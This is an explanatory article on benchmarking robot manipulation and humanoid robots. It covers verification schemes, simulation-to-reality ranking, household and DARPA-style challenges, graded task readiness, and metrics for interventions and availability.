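Hosted robots suit people who want to test a policy, but some laboratories also want to test their own arms and grippers. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) standardises the objects instead of the robot. Laboratories receive or print the same objects, follow the same instructions and use whatever robot they like. One kit contains steel pegs in five shapes and a transparent board whose holes leave a gap of 3, 1, 0.1 or 0.02 millimetres. The results should show at what precision a system starts to fail. Other tasks include laying a cable through clips, clearing a cluttered table and copying an arrangement of blocks from a picture.

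The organisers need to verify results from laboratories they have never visited. Each laboratory gets a limited number of trials and must register each one before starting it, so it can't film fifty attempts and submit the best. The server issues a one-time code that must be visible in the video, which rules out old footage. At random moments during the trial, the server also requests a hash of the current video frame. The hash is a short string that changes if even one byte of the image changes. A committee later checks the video against these hashes and scores it.

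These steps make it very hard to edit a recording, but by themselves they would not reveal a person controlling the robot remotely. The scores also measure whole systems, so a laboratory could score higher because of a better gripper rather than a better policy.

Cost is another obstacle to large physical tests. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a small farm of largely 3D-printed arms in cardboard enclosures. A one-arm station costs about $359 and a two-arm station $477. One person supervises three stations at once and, by a rough estimate, spends ten seconds per trial on resetting and scoring.

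The farm ran 2,518 trials of seven policies on 12 tasks, about 30 for each policy on each task. All seven policies learned from the same 50 demonstrations per task. π0.5 succeeded in 47.6% of its trials, its predecessor π0 in 35.1%, and the weakest policy in 15.0%. Relative performance varied widely by task. π0.5 took a tool out of its box in 13% of attempts, whereas Diffusion Policy, a specialist method without the large-scale pretraining of π0.5, succeeded in 63%. The seven policies made a total of 210 attempts to push a cable into a clip, and all of them failed.

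ArmnetBench reports several problems with its own tests. One camera was out of alignment for six of the seven policies, a cardboard carton and some velcro wore out during the tests, and operators decided for themselves when to give up on a trial. With about 360 trials per policy, π0.5's overall score has a margin of error of roughly five points either way from chance alone. A misaligned camera could easily shift a score by as much, and running more trials would not remove its effect.

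### One policy, four success rates

π0.5 appears in three of these tests, so its results can be compared directly:

| Test on real robots | How the testers trained π0.5 | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | one model per task, up to 1,000 demonstrations each | 300 | 43% |
| RoboChallenge | one model per robot type, about 50 demonstrations per task | 300 | 18% |
| RoboDojo | one model per robot type, 100 demonstrations per task | 180 | 13% |
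| ArmnetBench | one model per task, 50 demonstrations each | 359 | 48% |

The two RoboChallenge results come from the same tasks and robots, so the difference between 43% and 18% must come mostly from training. A model trained on only one task does much better, although it also had far more demonstrations here. Training may also explain part of the gap between RoboDojo and ArmnetBench, but their tasks differ too. A statement like "π0.5 succeeds 48% of the time" therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks, the robot and the amount of training. Comparing last year's score on one test with this year's score on another doesn't measure progress either.

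To find out whether a training method works, researchers have to hold everything else constant. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Science Robotics, 2026) is a good example. It compares policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained only on the task at hand, using about 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The real trials were blind and in random order, so testers could not place the objects in ways that favoured one policy, as the developers in the RoboChallenge experiment did. The pretrained policies succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and needed less data to learn new tasks.

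### Can robots reset and score their own trials?

The Toyota study was careful, but Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Rollout to Reset* that it still depended on people to judge the results. In most of these tests, people also put the objects back. Two systems are meant to automate both jobs.

AutoEval (2025) trains a reset policy for each task, which returns the objects to their starting positions, and a classifier that judges from images whether the trial succeeded. This works for single-step tasks because they usually end in one of a few ways, but a long-horizon task can fail at many points. If the task is to open a drawer, put a lemon in it and close it, the robot may stop with the drawer shut, with the drawer open and the lemon on its plate, or with the lemon on the table. The number of possible endings grows rapidly with the number of steps, and a single reset policy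 would need demonstrations for all of them.

HALTER, a system by Jiang and colleagues, breaks the reset into small skills such as "close the lower drawer" and "put the lemon from the table back on the plate". Every two seconds during a trial, it records where the objects are and how they relate to each other, for example that the lemon is in the drawer, so it can keep track of the lemon after the drawer closes. A language model reads this record, scores the trial and chooses which skills to run and in what order. After each skill, the system checks whether the expected change has happened and calls a person if it hasn't.

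The team tested HALTER on four long-horizon tasks with 25 trials each. To make the comparison fair, they gave their version of AutoEval the same language model for scoring:

| | Manual reset | AutoEval | HALTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored the scene | – | 52% | 76% |
| Scored the trial correctly | – | 76% | 90% |
| Trials that needed a person | 100 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Operator's time | 88 min | 44 min | 24 min |
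| Time per trial | 53 s | 104 s | 121 s |

On three new tasks with the same objects, HALTER recombined its skills and restored the scene in 74.7% of trials, while AutoEval restored it in 1.3%. AutoEval was not designed for tasks with several steps, so the gap is better evidence of the value of reusable skills than of AutoEval's performance at its intended job.

HALTER saves a lot of the operator's time, but it still needs help once in four trials, so it can't be left running overnight. In one trial out of ten, it misjudges how much of the task the robot completed, which could hide differences between policies, since many differ by less than ten points. In 9% of cases, it is wrong about whether a reset worked, and some of those errors would let the next trial begin from the wrong state. The skills that tidy the table are also vision-language-action policies, so they have trouble with the same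 kinds of objects as the policies they help to test. On a task whose reset involved a stock pot, HALTER restored the scene in only 48% of trials.

### Can a simulator put policies in the right order?

Whether a simulator can replace real trials depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose policies A and B succeed 80% and 60% of the time in simulation, but 40% and 30% of the time on a real robot. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, but its success rates are twice the real ones. That is good enough for a developer choosing between them, but not for a warehouse owner who needs to know how often the robot will succeed.

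NVIDIA claims that RoboLab, its simulated test of 120 tasks, ranks policies in the same order as they rank in the real world. On the RoboLab leaderboard, it cites a strong correlation with RoboArena's real-world ranking but gives no figure. Some published results fit the claim. Both tests rank π0-FAST, a variant of π0, above π0 itself, and in both, policies that encode movements crudely do worse than those that encode them more finely. But with so few comparisons, the two tests could easily agree by chance.

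There is more doubt about the new leaders. AMP1 led RoboLab on 5 December 2026, succeeding in 86.0% of 3,000 trials. SenseNova-RoboRSI came second with 57.1%, and π0.5 had 28.0%. The leaderboard classes the top two as agentic language models, in which a general model plans and issues commands step by step. All seven policies in the original RoboArena comparison were trained robot policies from two related families, so agreement about them is weak evidence about a different type of system. RoboClock showed that general models lose much of their advantage when the world keeps moving while they compute, so a simulator that waits for them would especially overstate their performance.

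RoboDojo allows a more direct check because it tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots. The rank correlation between the policies' average scores in the two settings was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. π0.5 came first in both, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on real robots, and StarVLA-α fell from fourth to eighth.

Ranking two policies in the wrong order does little harm if they are almost equally good. Atreya and colleagues account for this with a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any rival the test wrongly places above or below it, then averages these differences across all policies. For RoboDojo the average is about 4.5 points out of 100. Seven of the ten policies scored below 8 on the real robots, so an error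 of this size could move a policy from the bottom of the list to the middle.

RoboDojo's real and simulated tasks are not matched pairs, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as a test of transfer from simulation to reality. Part of the disagreement must come from the different tasks, and part from chance, because several weaker policies had three or fewer real successes. A fair test of a simulator would copy each real task exactly. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* names PolaRiS as a simulated test that correlates well with real performance, but PolaRiS's developers do not update it or add new entrants. Evidence of such a correlation covers the kinds of policy that existed when somebody ran the comparison, so it gets weaker as new kinds appear.

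### Can a simulator predict a success rate?

Predicting a success rate is harder. The most quoted figure, a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, is easy to misread. It comes from *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), by the company X Square Robot. To get this result, the company matched its simulated robots to its real ones in appearance and physics, and adjusted the controls until a simulated arm given the same commands as a real arm ended up within millimetres of the real arm's position.

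A linear correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, not whether they are equal. If every real score were half the simulated one, the correlation would be 1.0, but every predicted success rate would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.84, even the best-fitting line accounts for only about 71% of the variation in scores (0.84 squared). X Square Robot also measured the 0.84 on a single model, trained only on real data. It therefore seems to show that tasks which are hard for that model in simulation are also hard for it in reality. That is useful for designing tests, but it doesn't rank different policies or predict their success rates.

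A policy's simulated success rate depends heavily on the conditions the tester chooses. In X2Real, the best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in its training data and in 34.3% under new ones. The drop was steeper on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, where Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the best policy in simulation in July 2026, scored 22.0 in familiar scenes and 1.6 when the backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter changed. Even if the simulator's physics were perfect, the tester would have to know which of these conditions resembles the customer's building.

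Chen, Kimble and colleagues argue that strong results in simulation often overstate how reliably a robot will work, because the simulated physics is imperfect and the simulated sensor data are unrealistically clean. But simulated scores can also be lower than real ones. In RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of simulated trials and 12.8% of real ones. Human experts controlling the robots succeeded in 76.0% of trials in simulation, using virtual-reality equipment, and 100% on real robots, by moving a matching pair of arms. The tasks and controls both differed, so these numbers don't measure the simulator's error, but they do show that subtracting a standard amount from a simulated score won't correct it.

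The scores also go out of date quickly. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA led RoboDojo's simulated tasks in July with a success rate of 8.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's lowest published result is now more than twice that. None of the real-robot tests behind the table's π0.5 results included a general model like GPT-6 Astra, and Zhao and colleagues' trials on a real arm covered only six tasks. It is therefore still largely unknown whether the gains in simulation carry over to handling real objects such as chargers, mugs and pen caps.

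*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* proposes using a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. In the simplest version, a tester runs many simulated trials and a few matched pairs, in which the real and simulated robots start from the same state. The estimated real success rate is the rate from the many simulated trials plus the average difference in the pairs (real rate minus simulated rate). If the simulated rate is 70% and the real robot does 15 percentage points worse in the pairs, the corrected estimate is 55%.

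The saving depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree in individual trials. The variance of the estimate, which determines the width of its confidence interval, is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{simulated result})}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(\text{real}-\text{simulated result})}{n}$$

With thousands of simulated trials, the first term is negligible. Suppose that only the simulated robot succeeds in 20% of the pairs, and only the real one in 5%. The variance of the difference is 0.2275. Without a simulator, a real trial with a 55% success rate has a variance of 0.2475, so using the simulator saves only 8% of the real trials. If instead the two disagree in 15% of the pairs, and only the simulated robot succeeds in each, the variance falls to 0.1275 and the tester needs about half as many real trials. The first simulator, which matches the real outcome in 75% of the pairs, is therefore almost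 useless for certifying a success rate, though it may be adequate for weeding out bad policies before real trials begin.

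## Which physical tasks can robots do, and who sets the bar?

Even a precise success rate applies only to the tasks tested. Researchers often choose tasks that separate good policies from bad ones, so a test may consist of pushing one cable into one clip, which is not something people would buy a robot to do. Another approach is to start with a job people want done, such as cleaning a kitchen, and ask whether any robot can do it. The answer then depends heavily on how someone defines the job.

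### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best-known early test of this kind followed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when radiation kept workers from reaching equipment they needed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered prizes for robots that could do such work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based eight standard tests on tasks from the Fukushima response. At the trials in December 2013, robots had to drive a small vehicle, cross rubble, clear debris, open doors, climb a ladder, cut through a wall, turn valves and connect a fire hose.

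The challenge allowed a lot of human help. Operators guided the robots from a room with no view of the course, and DARPA degraded the data link so that the operators could not steer every movement. Each task was worth up to four points, one for each of three stages and a fourth if nobody had to touch the robot. The Japanese team Schaft won the trials with 27 points out of 32.

At the finals in June 2015, teams had an hour to complete eight tasks in a row, with no safety line to catch a falling robot. They could send people in to rescue the robot, but they took a ten-minute penalty for doing so. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean team KAIST won $2 million by finishing in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking. Many of its rivals fell, and only one got back up by itself.

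Each team had two attempts and only the better one counted, so the finals showed what the robots could do with skilled operators when a run went well. They showed much less about reliability, and almost nothing about whether the robots could have done the tasks without operators.

### A minimum standard for humanoids

Humanoid makers then went more than ten years without a comparable test. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International complains in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) that investors have put billions into humanoids without an agreed way to measure what the robots can do, and that marketing videos have taken the place of such measurement.

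NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, published in April 2026, proposes a remedy that is deliberately less ambitious than DARPA's challenge. Its tasks are meant to represent the minimum a buyer could expect from any humanoid on the market, whether for a factory, a home or a hospital. Most come from test methods NIST had already standardised. The tasks cover basic movement and handling, combinations of the two, work in confined spaces where the robot has to keep track of its whole body, and a little reasoning about the scene.

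NIST plans to build a limited number of compact test structures and give them to American manufacturers and regional test centres. It will also publish the designs so anyone can build or simulate the structures. Manufacturers can run the tests themselves or take their robots to NIST or a test centre. Under agreements that protect the companies' secrets, NIST will collect the results and combine them to show the state of the art.

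Combining the results should persuade more companies to take part, because a maker whose robot falls over has little reason to volunteer for a public test. But it makes the results much less useful to buyers. Suppose one humanoid can climb stairs but not open doors, and another can open doors but not climb stairs. A summary of the best results would show that humanoids can do both, even though no humanoid on sale can. An average would hide a strong robot among weak ones. And because participation is voluntary, the worst robots may never appear in the figures.

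In late May 2026, the benchmark was still a proposal, and NIST was asking manufacturers whether it had chosen the right tasks. The benchmark's outline doesn't explain how a remote-controlled robot's score would compare with an autonomous robot's.

The IEEE Humanoids conference in California, from 6 to 9 December 2026, will try out one possible way to set the bar. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that its writer has been working with NIST and others to stage humanoid challenges there. According to Humanoid.guide's *IEEE Humanoids 2026 puts factory labor at center of agenda*, 10 to 15 academic and commercial teams will attempt a circuit of mobility, dexterity and reasoning tasks. Teleoperated robots will earn points, but autonomous ones will earn more.

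### How many points is autonomy worth?

Other contests already set a numerical penalty for human intervention. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, 38 teams entered a household event held in an apartment. The robots tidied a living room, folded clothes, and washed and hung up laundry. They also had to stop on a spoken prompt, bring in a parcel, and resume the chores. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that if a person intervened at any point, the whole run counted as remote control and its weight fell by half.

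At a 2026 contest for legged robots, crossing the course autonomously earned four times as many points as crossing it under remote control, according to Quadruped Robot Challenges' *The IROS 2026 LRC*. The size of this bonus can decide who wins. Suppose one robot crosses ten times under remote control and another crosses three times autonomously. With the fourfold bonus, the autonomous robot wins 12 to 10. If remote-controlled crossings counted half as much as autonomous ones, as in Beijing, it would lose 5 to 3.

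No single weighting for autonomy in a combined score is correct, because the value of autonomy depends on what an operator costs and whether one is available. A combined score also hides which robots had an operator, and the Beijing rule treats a single nudge like an hour of steering. Organisers could avoid most of these problems by publishing separate results for autonomous and assisted runs.

### The household Olympics

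Holson, the roboticist who described how people train robots by teleoperation, takes a more informal approach. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges, which he demonstrated himself in a silver bodysuit. They make up five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Physical Intelligence entered all five. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives these results:

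| Event | Gold-medal task | Physical Intelligence's best medal |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up | Silver, for turning a sock inside out |
| Basic tool use | Unlock a door with a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Silver, for using a dog-waste bag |
| Slippery when wet | Clean a greasy pan | Gold |

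The company completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest ones to take a year or a year and a half. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter or turning a key would require a sense of touch, but the robots have no force sensors. Cameras near the grippers show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the policy learns how hard to press after enough examples.

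The robot was physically unable to win the two missing golds. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbid.

Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model, based on π0.6, separately for each task, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. On average, the policies succeeded in 52% of trials and completed 72% of the task, often doing most of a job without finishing it. At a 52% success rate, a robot given five such chores each evening would complete all five about once in 26 evenings, assuming the failures are independent.

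The company also fine-tuned a model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. It never finished a task, and on average completed only 9% of one. This is strong evidence that success depended on the earlier training on many other robot tasks, since a few hours of examples weren't enough without it.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson responded with 15 harder tasks, including separating an egg, hammering in a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. Robots may take ten times as long as Holson did, which gives them 46 minutes for the duvet. After commenters complained that a robot could pass a cleaning task by waving a sponge around, he added a rule that a robot wiping up ketchup must leave no residue. Entrants have to submit a video without cuts, but Holson gave up on requiring companies to show it at normal speed.

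Holson still offers a medal for a stricter version of the key task too. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table, but in Holson's version someone drops the key into one gripper and the robot has to use it without help from the other. Whether a robot "can use a key" can depend on details like these.

### Fourteen tasks and five grades

Holson's medals show that a robot has done something at least once. In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), Rivière and Denain tried to judge how close robots are to doing a job commercially. They defined 14 tasks and looked for the best robot at each, whether it was a humanoid, an arm, a drone or a submarine. They used four criteria, namely reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and practical constraints, and transfer to new objects and places. Each task then received one of five grades:

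| Grade | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
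| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in the real world, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven value and adequate safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

The grades are informed judgments with no numerical cut-offs, and the bar differs between tasks. A robot can take ten times as long as a person to fold laundry and still pass, but only four times as long to assemble furniture. For cooking, it must make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and also learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that these requirements make cooking harder than furniture assembly by definition. Cooking would probably have received a higher grade if they had required only a good sandwich.

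### Picking, assembling and cleaning

A warehouse picking robot has to move objects of very different weight and fragility with over 99% reliability, a figure Rivière and Denain based on interviews with roboticists, not on published trials. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks goods, grips a book differently from a bag of sweets and works at close to human speed. Its job is easier in other ways because it works in an area without people, hardly moves from its place, and takes items from storage pods that Amazon can design to suit it. A year earlier, Vulcan was officially in a test phase, but Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes, was fully on the market. Commercial use is better evidence for the grade than the reliability estimate is.

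Furniture assembly is at the other end of the scale. The task is to build something like IKEA's Nordkisa dressing table, sturdy enough for normal use, without having trained on that product. The robot would have to use tools, handle parts of many shapes and carry out a long plan, skills it would also need to repair machines. The best example in February was the Berkeley robot that positions planks while a person drives in the screws. It had mastered only that small part of the job, with one kind of plank.

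Cleaning a kitchen is harder to grade, because robots can do many of the parts. The task is to load and start the dishwasher, clean and put away other items, and remove visible debris from surfaces. Figure's humanoid can load plates, bowls and glasses, add detergent and start the machine, about 40% more slowly than a person, but it hasn't been shown to handle forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots wipe counters, scrub a pan and put utensils in drawers.

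No single robot had done the whole job, though, and that would be harder than doing any one part. A robot that succeeded at each of the three parts 80% of the time would clean the whole kitchen only 51% of the time, assuming the failures were independent. It would also have to handle dried food and a nearly full dishwasher, conditions nobody had tested.

### Transfer separates demonstrations from deployment

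Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle to wider use is achieving transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. To be of much use in a home, for example, a robot has to handle new pans without being retrained.

When Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot using a key, the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. This suggests that it had learned the particular locks in the demonstration, and the company showed no others. A skill limited to particular locks has little commercial value. A factory that needs the same key in the same lock all day can buy an ordinary machine that does it faster and more reliably, and a household needs a robot that can use the household's own key.

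Training a robot to open many locks takes much more data than training it to open one. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data. If nine hours of data are enough for one sock on one table, one step would take 90 hours and two steps 900, or more than five months of full-time work. He now expects useful home robots to be at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

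Rivière and Denain found real evidence of transfer for only two tasks, folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, both household tasks in the top half of the grades. A model from Physical Intelligence folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms nearly as well as a model trained in those rooms.

But transfer is neither sufficient for deployment nor always necessary. The tidying robot worked in new homes but often failed on the first try, so nobody was selling it for tidying. Warehouse robots reached the market largely because their owners could keep the surroundings the same. Transfer matters so much in homes and on construction sites because people can remove very little of the variation there.

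### Why navigation is ahead

Navigation was the only one of the three areas where every task had reached at least pilot deployment. Wheeled robots had been delivering food in parts of Japan for nearly two years, drones were delivering it in several American cities, and autonomous wheelchairs were taking passengers between floors at Narita Airport. The Hydrus underwater drone inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres and costs $45,000, while competing machines cost over $1 million.

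Rivière and Denain give three reasons why robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. Small errors in movement usually do no harm, since a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off its path but can't pick up a glass if its gripper is ten centimetres off. A robot that is only moving around also doesn't have to control how hard it presses on things. Finally, training in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably for movement, because it involves fewer contacts that could be simulated incorrectly.

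A simulated test from November 2026 shows the same gap. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine general-purpose AI models in charge of a virtual humanoid. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the rack across 90 dishwasher trials. They could move boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between the robot's palms, without closing its fingers.

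The definitions also favour navigation. The underwater task excludes handling objects, and the wheelchair may call a lift through software, so it doesn't have to press a button. Most robots that move around buildings work in places already mapped, and Rivière and Denain found little evidence that their abilities transfer to new ones. Navigation has therefore reached customers partly because it tolerates errors and partly because operators restrict where the robots go. Batteries also limit how long the robots can run, with the best four-legged robots lasting about two hours and wheeled ones 10 to 20.

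### Which grades have changed since February 2026?

New results justify raising the grade for folding laundry from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment". In February the strongest commercial evidence came from DYNA Robotics, whose machines folded towels and napkins for businesses. Rivière and Denain did not give the higher grade then because no robot was folding the full range of basic clothes commercially.

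Two weeks later, Physical Intelligence published results from its customers. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave Robotics laundry robot running π0.6 worked autonomously 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners. A cleaner's shop presumably handles much more varied items than a towel service. This is still a small pilot, and people have to cover for the robot for nearly five minutes in every hour.

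"Folding basic laundry" is also a small part of doing the laundry. Fung notes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Both judgments can be correct because Rivière and Denain ask only for folding and exclude shirts the robot would have to unbutton first.

The same customer results include a robot that packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer who reports better success rates with each new model, but also mentions a remote intervention team. Packing orders resembles sorting packages, but it doesn't require the robot to make barcodes readable. Package sorting should therefore stay graded "validated in lab".

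Tidying a bedroom also keeps its grade, though the evidence is now much better. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and put them away, and make beds, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Figure collected no data in these homes and did not adjust the system between them.

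The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed it in 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same, so this is the clearest demonstration so far that broad training helps robots in unfamiliar homes. But the robots still failed nearly half the time, and this was a test rather than a pilot, which would need paying or at least regular users.

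Cleaning a kitchen stays at "significant limits in lab". If general-purpose models could do it by writing code, developers might not need to train a policy for every kitchen. The Artificial Analysis test partly measured whether they can. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save notes, then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, which is impressive transfer. But no model completed the dishwasher task, and in a separate test, seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile.

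Even a perfect result in the furniture assembly contest at the IROS robotics conference in September 2026 would barely affect the grade. The rules in IROS 2026's *Can a humanoid assemble a flat‑pack on its own?* require a humanoid to build a children's table whose legs twist on by hand. The robot gets one run, nobody may steer it, and it loses points each time a person physically helps. A perfect result would show two-handed coordination and the ability to follow a plan, but not tool use or transfer, because the table needs no tools and all teams receive more than 500 recorded examples of the same table and an exact simulation of the scene.

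### What task lists leave out

The choice of tasks strongly affects how capable robots seem. At the Beijing games, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. The track is predictable, so the result is little evidence of whether the same robot could handle a less predictable task, such as picking up a sock. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Scientific American, warns that people who see a machine do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence.

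More practical lists are selective too. Holson picked tasks he thought somebody would soon be able to do, so how soon robots completed them partly reflects how well he guessed. Rivière and Denain included only tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to assess. This is sensible, but it leaves out jobs nobody has filmed a robot attempting, which are likely to be the hardest. Their 14 grades therefore probably make robots look more capable of physical work as a whole than they are.

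The organisers in Beijing asked businesses and emergency services what they needed before designing the events. The hotel contest gave robots 30 minutes to move luggage, restock rooms and make beds, and the restaurant contest deducted points for setting a microwave timer more than a minute wrong. A city official, Liu Weiliang, claims in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that performance in these events is itself evidence of commercial viability. The tasks are realistic, but a robot can win a contest with a single good half-hour, which doesn't show that it could do a hotel's work reliably every day.

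Medals for uncut videos are even weaker evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one good video in three attempts. One that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 90% chance if the team films 22 attempts. Viewers couldn't tell from the videos which robot was more reliable. Requiring entrants to announce their attempts in advance, as ManipulationNet does, would solve most of this problem with little extra effort.

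Training for the test is harder to prevent, and entrants may also exploit how a test works. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams that volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. A team could abandon the comparisons that its own policy was losing.

Physical Intelligence practised for Holson's tasks, as the rules allowed, so its result shows that it could use less than nine hours of data to teach a robot an unfamiliar household skill well enough to succeed about half the time. That is very useful to a factory that needs one new skill, and reducing the hours needed per skill would be real progress. But a household involves hundreds of small jobs. Teaching a thousand of them at nine hours each would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work, and the robot would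 still have learned to handle only the objects it had practised with.

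## How is work without human help measured?

A robot at work repeats the same task, and each attempt starts from whatever state the last one left. Separate trials don't test this, because a person resets the scene before each one. *Practice Is Not Free* describes an arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back, with a separate policy for each direction. When a person placed the cube by hand, the policy for putting it in the tray succeeded in 10 of 10 trials. When the arm worked continuously, the same policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts, or 60%.

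### What separate trials leave out

One cause of such failures is drift, a gradual change in the starting state. In an early version of the cube test, the arm failed all five attempts because it started each one wherever the last had ended, while all the demonstrations had started from a fixed resting position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts solved the problem.

Objects also jam or roll out of reach, and a policy can get stuck repeating a movement that doesn't work. In its first session, the cube arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it. The software would have retried indefinitely, at 48 seconds per attempt. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that a robot can look competent at every step while small errors build up and cause a failure much later.

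*Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress should be measured over a whole deployment lasting days or months, rather than by the episode, meaning one attempt between two resets. A robot that starts afresh each time gains little by remembering where people keep things or which repair worked last week. It also never has to decide when to recharge or show whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

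Two practical objections are that separate trials are a cheap intermediate step and that long tests favour rich laboratories. He and colleagues partly accept both. They would keep the cheap trials and add long simulated runs and short real ones, such as 72 hours in a mock apartment where objects move, a route gets blocked and supplies run out. They also admit that their case would be weaker if rankings from separate trials reliably predicted which robots need the least help. Few robots have been through both kinds of test, so it's too early to tell whether they do. The cube arm supports their argument, but it is one cheap machine handling one object. Separate trials are still the easier way to compare two policies from the same starting state, but they are a poor basis for deciding how many people a warehouse needs to look after its robots.

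### Output, interventions and human time

Suppose a robot completes N tasks in a period T, during which people intervene K times and spend a total time H helping. Five common measures can be calculated from these four numbers. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of an autonomous forklift for construction sites, reports all four. The forklift loaded 84 pallets in 303 minutes, with 25 interventions and 13 minutes of manual control.

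| Measure | Formula | Forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | N / T | 16.6 |
| Mean time between interventions (MTBI) | T / K | 12.1 minutes |
| Intervention rate | K / T | 5.0 per hour |
| Interventions per success | K / N | 0.30 |
| Human seconds per success | H / N | 9.3 |

The number of interventions can be a poor measure of how much human work they require. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a fleet of robots that also needed five interventions in an hour, but these averaged 217 seconds, compared with 31 for the forklift. The fleet's supervisor spent 18 minutes of the hour steering robots by hand, about seven times as long as the forklift's operators did.

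These figures usually leave out the time people spend watching the robots. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), four-legged robots that map trees walked by themselves more than 90% of the time, but one person supervised each mission and another followed the robot with a remote control. Each hour of robot work therefore took about two hours of human work.

An intervention also costs robot time, because the machine stands still until someone has dealt with the problem. Availability is the share of time in which a robot can work:

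$$\text{availability}=\frac{\text{mean time between failures}}{\text{mean time between failures}+\text{mean time to repair}}$$

Early warehouse picking arms show why repair time matters. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes arms that grasped the item in 80% of attempts. A person had to step in after 40% of the failures, and because the arms were dangerous to approach, the whole line had to stop for about six minutes each time. At those rates, an arm needs a person once every 12.5 attempts on average. If it makes an attempt every 12 seconds, it works for two and a half minutes and then waits for six, so its availability is 29%.

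Raising the success rate to 99% would increase availability to 89%. Keeping the success rate at 80% but clearing each failure in 30 seconds, perhaps by remote control, would increase availability to 83%. Fast help would therefore improve this robot's availability almost as much as cutting its failures twentyfold.

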